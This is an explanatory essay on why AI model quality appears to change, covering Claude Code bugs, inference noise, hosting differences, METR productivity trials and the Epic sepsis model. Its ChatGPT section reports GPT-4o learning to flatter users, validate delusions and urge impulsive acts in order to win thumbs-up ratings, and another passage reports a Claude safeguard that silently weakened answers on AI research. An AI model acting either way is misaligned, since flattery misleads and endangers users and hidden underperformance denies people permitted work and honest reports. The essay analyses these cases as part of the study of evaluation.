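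Anthropic gives further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final result may miss it. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The worst of the misrouting came from two changes made more than three weeks apart. Engineers did not connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with the load-balancing change, which seemed routine and would have been harmless on its own.

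### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, was about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes. The API, which developers use to call the model directly, was not affected, so the company could rule out the weights and the servers early and look at the product built around them.

| Change | Dates | Intended benefit | Result |
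|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared when someone resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug cleared it again at every later turn |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

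Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort because, at the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after the company made the setting more visible. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

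The caching bug came from a change to how Claude Code handles the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation, so that at each turn the model has access to its reasons for previous edits. Anthropic also stores the processed conversation in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but discards that copy after a period of inactivity. When someone returned after more than an hour, the system had to process the whole conversation again. The change was supposed to shorten the conversation by removing old reasoning once, at that point.

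Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request made the system keep only the most recent block of reasoning. The model kept editing files but lost its record of why it had made earlier edits. It seemed forgetful and repetitive to users, and it sometimes made odd choices of tools. Users also complained that they were using up their allowances too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug explains this too, because each deletion made the cached copy useless.

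The length limit in the prompt was 25 words for text between actions and 100 words for final answers, unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7.

This limit is a clear case of confounding, because Anthropic introduced it on the same day as Opus 4.7. Someone who compared Opus 4.6 in early April with Opus 4.7 on 17 April would have blamed the new model for the effect of the new prompt. Comparing the two models on 17 April would have removed that problem, since both then had the limit. Default settings could still distort a comparison, because Anthropic later set the default effort for Opus 4.7 one level higher than for its other models. People who leave the settings alone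 are therefore comparing different amounts of thinking as well as different models.

Outside evidence supports the complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort, lost reasoning or a worse model could each produce that pattern, so the audit is much better evidence that something changed than of the cause. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

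### How the caching bug stayed hidden

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff. Finding and confirming the cause then took more than a week. Anthropic gives two main reasons.

One reason the bug was hard to find is that many employees were using versions for testing new features instead of the product that customers had. An unrelated experiment with message queues, which ran only inside the company, also made the bug harder to reproduce. Another unrelated change, to how the program displayed the model's thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could install the public version, try to reproduce the complaint and see nothing wrong.

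The other reason is that the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. How rare such sessions are depends on the user. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in recently started ones. Testing only fresh sessions would have introduced selection bias by missing most of his work.

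### A case with no single cause

A wave of complaints may not have a large hidden fault behind it. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had been reporting worse results since around the launch of a new model in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team investigated and found several small problems but no large one.

The team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed those machines. User retention data gave this finding some support. The team also found a token selection bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, as had happened in Anthropic's corrupted output. This bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests of recent prompt changes and the web search feature showed no decline.

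Some of the decline came from changes in how people used the tool. Codex replaces a conversation with a summary when it gets too long, and a growing share of sessions used these summaries. The team confirmed in evaluations that performance falls as they accumulate. People were also connecting more external tools, though Codex performed better with simpler set-ups in the team's evaluations. Under these conditions, an unchanged model would have performed worse on average even on hardware with no faults.

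### The same weights on different machines

The same weights can behave differently even when no hardware or software is faulty. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of addition can change with the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. The difference is usually harmless, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may then be different.

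Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running four models in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token, so each model's runs should in theory have been identical. The results for one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, show how much the number format and the test matter.

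| Number format | Standard deviation of score, AIME 2024 | Standard deviation of score, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit, coarser rounding) | 9.15 points | 1.04 points |
| FP16 (16-bit, finer rounding) | 5.74 points | 1.12 points |
| FP32 (32-bit) | 0 | 0.12 points |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems, whereas chance differences average out over MATH500's 500 problems. Models that don't write out long reasoning varied by under 2 points on AIME. Repeated runs will average out this variation because it is scattered around the model's usual performance, but they won't average out the effect of misrouting, which always lowers quality.

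Batch size could matter for safety if it changed whether a model refuses a harmful request. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, gave models the same prompts under different batch conditions. In a first test of three small models, automated scoring suggested that safety-related answers changed in 0.51% of cases and other answers in 0.14%. But most of the changes were scoring errors. One reviewer checked 63 candidates by hand and found that 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. A larger test with 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change more often than others.

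Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases. Twenty-two changed again with standard software, but none did with software designed to give the same result at any batch size. The effect is therefore real but rare in these small models, and Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the batch setting users will get.

Computing resources can also change a score when a model works as an agent. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest one. Raising the limit to three times the benchmark's specification prevented most crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, extra memory let the model solve problems in ways that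 had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

Memory limits are thus an effect modifier as well as a source of error. Tight limits favour models that write lean code, and loose limits favour models that use heavy tools. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards unless the set-ups match. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

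### Differences between hosting companies

The largest documented gaps are between companies that host the same open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. In August 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosts with a reference, its own installation of the official weights. On a test of tool calling, which requires a model to issue correctly formatted commands to other software, some hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the strictest limits on output length scored at most half the reference score on a science test, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. However, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

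These gaps are at least as large as those between one model generation and the next. Someone who tried gpt-oss-120b on a poor host would reasonably conclude that the model was bad at using tools. Causes of the gaps include faulty handling of tool calls, less reasoning at the same requested setting, and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory.

Hosts can also fix these problems, so old comparisons go out of date. Durner notes in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that an earlier comparison put gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock 6.3 points behind the leading host on a science benchmark, but that higher accuracies appeared later.

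Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, found "widespread" differences between its own service and other hosts. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd scores that users reported came from wrong settings for choosing tokens. The company now publishes tests for particular faults. For example, a mathematics test with very long answers can reveal cache errors and quantisation damage that short answers hide. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can check their installations before customers use them.

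Some hosts may deliberately serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *AgentProv* cites an audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models because their answers did not follow the expected distribution. A host might substitute a cheaper model on every request or only on some, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. As with misrouting, substitution on a small fraction of requests is hard to detect, and it still saves the host money.

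A difference in answers doesn't prove substitution, though. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a host's own system prompt can cause text-based tests to wrongly indicate substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) makes a similar point about audits that rely on a single reference installation, since a host may legitimately run the model differently.

Customers also can't rule out that a company has changed its model on purpose. In its April 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. In June it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard for requests aimed at developing frontier language models. The model's documentation said that the safeguard would "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026)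 that it would make the safeguard visible. The safeguard was meant to prevent misuse, not to cut costs, but a researcher who tested Fable 5 on that kind of work without reading the documentation could have mistaken its effect for a lack of ability.

### Which remedies would have caught which faults?

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. After the 2026 faults, it promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, improve its automated code review, and test every change to the system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model. It also promised to gradually roll out changes that might make the model less intelligent, with a "soak period" of use before wider release to give slow problems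 time to emerge.

| Fault | Best match among the remedies | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Continuous checks on live systems | A 0.8% fault disappears in the average unless results are split by server |
| Corrupted output | A new test for unexpected characters | It would find Thai in an English answer but not a syntax error in code |
| Top-k error | More sensitive evaluations | They have to run on TPUs at the batch sizes that trigger it |
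| Lower default effort | Gradual rollout | Anthropic's tests had already found a small loss |
| Caching bug | Soak period and better code review | Testers have to leave sessions idle and come back |
| Length limit | Broad evaluations of each prompt change | The loss showed up on only one evaluation |

The evidence is strongest for the last two rows. Broader evaluations found the harm from the length limit, though only after release. Anthropic also gave its code-review tool the changes that had introduced the caching bug, along with the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single bug that the company already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how often the tool would catch other bugs or raise false alarms.

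Moving staff to the public version might not have been enough to expose the caching bug, because the display change hid it in most command-line sessions of that version too. Staff would also have had to work as customers like Willison do, returning to old sessions for hours at a time.

Better records would help with most of these faults. Tibo reports that OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. If a company also records the software version, effort setting and system prompt behind each answer, it can compare answers produced under the same conditions when complaints rise. Such records would have made the misrouting and the length limit much easier to isolate, but they would have helped less with the caching bug until someone also recorded whether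 a session had been idle.

When Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium, it knew that medium effort was faster and slightly less intelligent, but it misjudged how much users would mind. Benchmarks cannot measure this, but Anthropic could have estimated it better by giving medium effort to a random half of users and asking both halves about their work.

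## How can a randomised test with real users still mislead?

If Anthropic had given medium effort to a random half of its users, hidden differences between users could not have biased the comparison, because only chance would have separated the two halves. Anthropic would have learned how the setting affected the people in the test, provided one user's setting didn't affect another's work. But it could still have drawn the wrong conclusion if those people were unlike its other users, if it failed to record something that mattered, or if a harm took longer to appear than the test lasted.

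In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT after a successful randomised test. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because of a fault that the test had not measured. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured a sensible outcome in its trials of AI coding tools, but programmers began to withhold the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

### An update that passed its A/B test

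ChatGPT then ran on a model called GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated five times in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual review:

1. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
2. Experienced staff talked with the new version, in what the company informally called "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users but also with questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
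4. A small number of users received the new version in an A/B test. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

The April update generally did well on automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The company had discussed that risk for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because it gave the good figures more weight than a few testers' impressions.

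The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gives a less flattering account of the decision. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the version labelled "HH" internally won because users came back more often. It also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that managers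 approved it anyway. If so, someone had identified the problem before launch, and the failure was partly one of judgment. On either account, OpenAI had measured how often people returned but had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against it.

### How the model learned to flatter

In the last part of GPT-4o's training, OpenAI scored the model's answers to prompts with several reward signals and trained it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals covered qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

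An example with invented numbers shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose a candid answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 6 from signals based on users' reactions, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. Each answer's total is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on users' reactions | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 7.4 | 6.2 |
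| 60% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Suppose two changes each add 30% to the weight on users' reactions, and the model stays candid with either change alone but flatters users with both. A team that tests the changes one at a time will miss the problem. OpenAI's actual changes may not have combined so neatly. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before releasing it, so it could have caught an interaction if one of its tests had measured sycophancy.

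Thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery because people usually give them straight after reading an answer. Someone who shares a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, and will click long before finding out whether it was. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

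The A/B test could not correct this error because it relied on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not its responses are good.

### A missing outcome

The finding that users liked the update was probably correct. But the new version affected both users' approval and the quality of the advice they got, and OpenAI measured only approval. Sycophancy could be called a hidden confounder here only loosely, because users were assigned to versions at random.

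The usual remedies for confounding would not have helped. With ten times as many users, or two groups matched perfectly on age and experience, OpenAI would have learned more precisely how much people liked being flattered. OpenAI needed a different measurement, such as how often the model endorses a plan it ought to question.

An A/B test also measures only the difference between two versions. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too. Even a good measure of sycophancy will show little difference between versions that are about equally sycophantic, so a company also needs an absolute standard.

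A longer test might have helped less than one would expect, because the flattery appeared quickly. OpenAI saw that something was wrong within about two days of giving everyone the update. Other harms are slower, such as coming to depend on a chatbot or acting on its bad advice. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can attribute those cases to the April update, which was in use for only a few days, and there is no comparison group. But they show a problem with using return visits to measure success, because someone whose delusions a chatbot is feeding may come back every day.

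After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to users who want to give feedback. The new tests should catch a repeat of this fault, but they will not catch a different one that nobody has thought of. The list of things worth measuring also keeps changing. OpenAI noted, for example, that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier.

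Hands-on testing and alpha users can add to that list. People who volunteer for an alpha version don't represent the average user well, but they can describe a problem in their own words before anyone has a metric for it. It is harder to say how much weight their unease deserves. A company that blocked every launch a tester disliked would release very little, so it would need to track how often such warnings proved justified.

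### METR's first trial of coding tools

METR wanted to know how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers on their real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. Because the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill between programmers did not distort the comparison.

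The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The outcome was the percentage change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. These models are now several generations old, and the figure reflects the tools of that period.

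The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks on which programmers could use AI were slightly harder, judging by forecasts of their difficulty. Becker and colleagues adjusted for those forecasts, which reduced the difference to 19%. They could do this only because they had recorded the forecasts before the coin toss.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by about 19%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, which were even further off. This is probably the best argument for running such trials, since a survey of the same people would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

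Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the slowdown. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. These observations suggest that familiarity is an effect modifier, though the trial was too small to establish this. Someone starting a small new project might have worked much faster with the same tools. Claiming that AI slowed down programmers in general extends the result to people who weren't in the trial.

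### The tasks that went missing

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a wider range of projects. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Programmers | 16 | 57, of whom 10 had been in the first trial |
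| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) | Returning programmers: −18% (−38% to +9%); new programmers: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Negative figures mean that AI saved time. Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so taken at face value the data are compatible with a large saving, no effect or a small slowdown. The main problem, though, is that some tasks are missing from the data. According to METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other programmers declined to take part at all, because the coin toss would have made them do about half of their work without AI.

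Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to nine hours and the other five to one hour, so the total falls from 100 hours to 50, a saving of 50%. But the programmer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks on which AI helps most. The remaining six would take 60 hours without AI and 46 with it, a saving of 23%. A trial that randomised those six tasks would, on average, find that 23% saving, which is correct for the submitted tasks but less than half the saving across all ten.

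This selection bias arises before the coin toss, so the comparison between the two conditions remains fair. Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after learning they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. These unfinished tasks do bias the comparison. As an extreme example, suppose half of the tasks take two hours, half take ten, and AI makes no difference. If programmers abandon every long task they have to do without AI, the average completed task takes two hours without AI and six hours with it, so AI appears to triple the time. METR thought this problem was less severe than the withheld tasks, but it biases the estimate in the same direction if people abandon the longest tasks.

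Other problems could make the estimate too high or too low. Programmers often did something else while an AI agent worked, which made it hard for them to say how long the original task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had used AI. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these programmers.

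*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), tries to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. Across the whole second trial, AI reduced the time spent on tasks by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where programmers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the programmer whom AI seemed to help most, it was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing half resembled the upper end of those observed, which raised the overall reduction to about 20%. TFD deliberately made choices that favoured a large effect, but the true figure could still be higher, because programmers may have withheld tasks unlike any in the observed data, such as ones that AI could cut from 20 hours to two.

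Lower pay probably made the selection worse. Someone who dislikes working without AI may put up with it for $150 an hour and refuse for $50. METR judged from its interviews and surveys that rising expectations of AI were the main cause and that pay contributed. METR could have separated the two effects by offering the old rate to a random subset of the people it approached and comparing the share who agreed at each rate.

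The pay cut is also one reason not to treat the change between the two trials, from 19% slower to 18% faster in less than a year, as a measure of progress. Only ten of the original 16 programmers came back, for a third of the pay, and many participants were by then holding back their most suitable tasks. Based on conversations with participants, METR believes that AI was helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its own data very weak evidence of how much more.

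### Slow trials and fast releases

A longer trial gives slow effects time to appear, but the model may be out of date by the end. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that a randomised trial can take two years or more from planning to final measurements, and the model it tested may no longer be available by then.

Even an eight-week trial can be long compared with the pace of AI releases. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI or one that had only the internet, and asked them to do laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to Luca Righetti, who helped to run it and described its lessons for METR (2026). Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

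The biology trial was still worth running. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and many people expected AI to help novices a great deal in the laboratory. The trial found some signs that AI helped with individual steps, but no significant effect on how many people completed all three core tasks. This result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. The trial also established how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about, and later trials can use this as a baseline.

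A trial like this measures the model together with people's skill in using it. Forty per cent of the participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the AI work out what had gone wrong. People may get better at this with practice, and other companies may build tools that make the model easier to use. An eight-week result can therefore understate what the same model will later help people do, which is a problem for anyone using that result to decide whether the model is safe.

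Righetti proposes running thorough trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests predict what happens with real people. Companies would go on using the cheaper tests for each release. This makes sense only if a company can still tighten its safeguards when a later trial reveals a danger, and a company that lets anyone download a model's weights cannot take them back. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. However, it took a team of four more than a year, and Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

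### METR's redesign

METR considered several ways to replace its second trial. Each would reduce some of the selection, at a price.

| Design | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | People would be more willing to follow the rules | Slow effects would not have time to appear |
| Each programmer works either always with AI or never | Nobody could withhold particular tasks | More people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise |
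| Everyone does the same task | Programmers could not choose tasks to suit the trial | The task may not resemble their real work |
| Questionnaires | Nobody would have to give up AI | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Records of ordinary use | They cover far more work at low cost | People choose when to use AI, so confounding returns |

METR has tried several of these. Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to look for an upper limit on the productivity gain. Her analysis came out a week before the redesign announcement and appears in METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research.

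In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked how much faster AI made people and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The gap may be partly because people take on work that AI has made quick but that isn't very important, such as building an elaborate dashboard for their data. The choice of outcome matters here as it did for ChatGPT, since a trial that times individual tasks doesn't measure whether they were worth doing.

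The survey also has a selection problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking this is because its employees knew about the earlier trial and corrected for people's tendency to overestimate, but they may have corrected too much or had different work.

The newest result comes from a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They were randomly assigned to use one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

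This design avoids much of the trouble in the second trial, because participants cannot withhold a task and nobody has to work without AI. But the pilot compares a newer model with an older one, whereas the earlier trials compared AI with no AI. The 1.8 is therefore not comparable to the 4% or 18% from the second trial. The pilot's comparison may be more useful to a company deciding whether to replace one version with another. However, it covers a single task with an easily measured outcome, and Fable 5's advantage could be larger or smaller on other work. Repeating the comparison on a random sample of tasks from researchers' ordinary work would show how much the advantage varies.

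## Why does the same medical model perform differently across hospitals?

Like METR's result from a single task, a medical model's accuracy at one hospital may not carry over to another. A well-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems built the model into the electronic record software it sells to hospitals. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

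Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and the second in 2022. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first, according to Epic's figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026).

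### Measuring a warning system

Most studies of the model report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a score ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on where a hospital sets its alert threshold.

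Three other measures do depend on the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis:

predictive value = correct alerts / (correct alerts + false alerts)

Predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity at two hospitals, but 7% of patients develop sepsis at one and 2% at the other. About 29% of the patients it flags at the first hospital would develop sepsis, compared with about 10% at the second.

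| Per 10,000 patients | 7% develop sepsis | 2% develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 200 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 560 | 160 |
| False alerts (15% of the other patients) | 1,395 | 1,470 |
| Predictive value | 29% | 10% |

Staff at the first hospital see about 2.5 false alerts for every correct one, while staff at the second see about nine. A nurse who moved from the first hospital to the second would probably think the software was worse, even though it detects sepsis equally well in both.

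### The first version's record

The first version did badly in its best-known outside test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and reports an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It produced alerts on 18% of all stays, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients a warning is most likely to help.

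Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

Other hospitals got different results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in a single network, the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. Each hospital supplied more than 30,000 records, so chance cannot explain the gap.

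### The second version in four health systems

The second version replaces a single weighted sum of risk factors with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They compared each site's results at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

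| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic centre | One academic centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
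| Predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its predictive value from 7% to 14%. But about three quarters or more of the patients flagged by the second version did not have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every sepsis case that began within the next 12 hours.

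The model had its best AUC at MetroHealth but a lower predictive value there than in Oregon, where it ranked patients less well. Sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon, which raised the predictive value there, just as the higher rate did in the invented example.

The 60% figure excludes some patients, as the last row of the table shows. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count has not come back, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases there catches only about 42% of all cases, compared with about 54% at Emory. Much of that difference may come from how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood.

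### Different patients

In the nine-hospital network, the first version did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick people. The pattern has exceptions, such as the AUCs Patel and colleagues list of 0.60 at a hospital where 6.5% of patients had sepsis and 0.70 at one where 8.2% did.

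The mix of patients can change the AUC even if the model works equally well for each kind of patient. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a network of nine hospitals around Boston. The overall AUC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. The model can easily rank these patients below someone with sepsis, which raises the overall AUC. The model can therefore have a higher AUC at a hospital with many minor emergencies without being any better at detecting sepsis on its wards.

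This also affects comparisons over time. Michigan's 0.63 for the first version came from hospital admissions, while its 0.82 for the second came from a group that included emergency visits. Some of the apparent improvement may be due to the extra patients.

Patient mix is an effect modifier when researchers compare one version of a model across hospitals, but it becomes a confounder when they compare different versions at different hospitals. The old version scored 0.84 at one of Wong and colleagues' sites, and the new version scored 0.82 at Michigan. Anyone with only those two numbers would conclude that Epic had made the model worse. Running both versions on the same patients avoids this problem. A hospital could also reweight another hospital's results to match its own patients, as with the experts and novices in the invented rollout, but only for characteristics that both hospitals have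 recorded.

### Different definitions of sepsis

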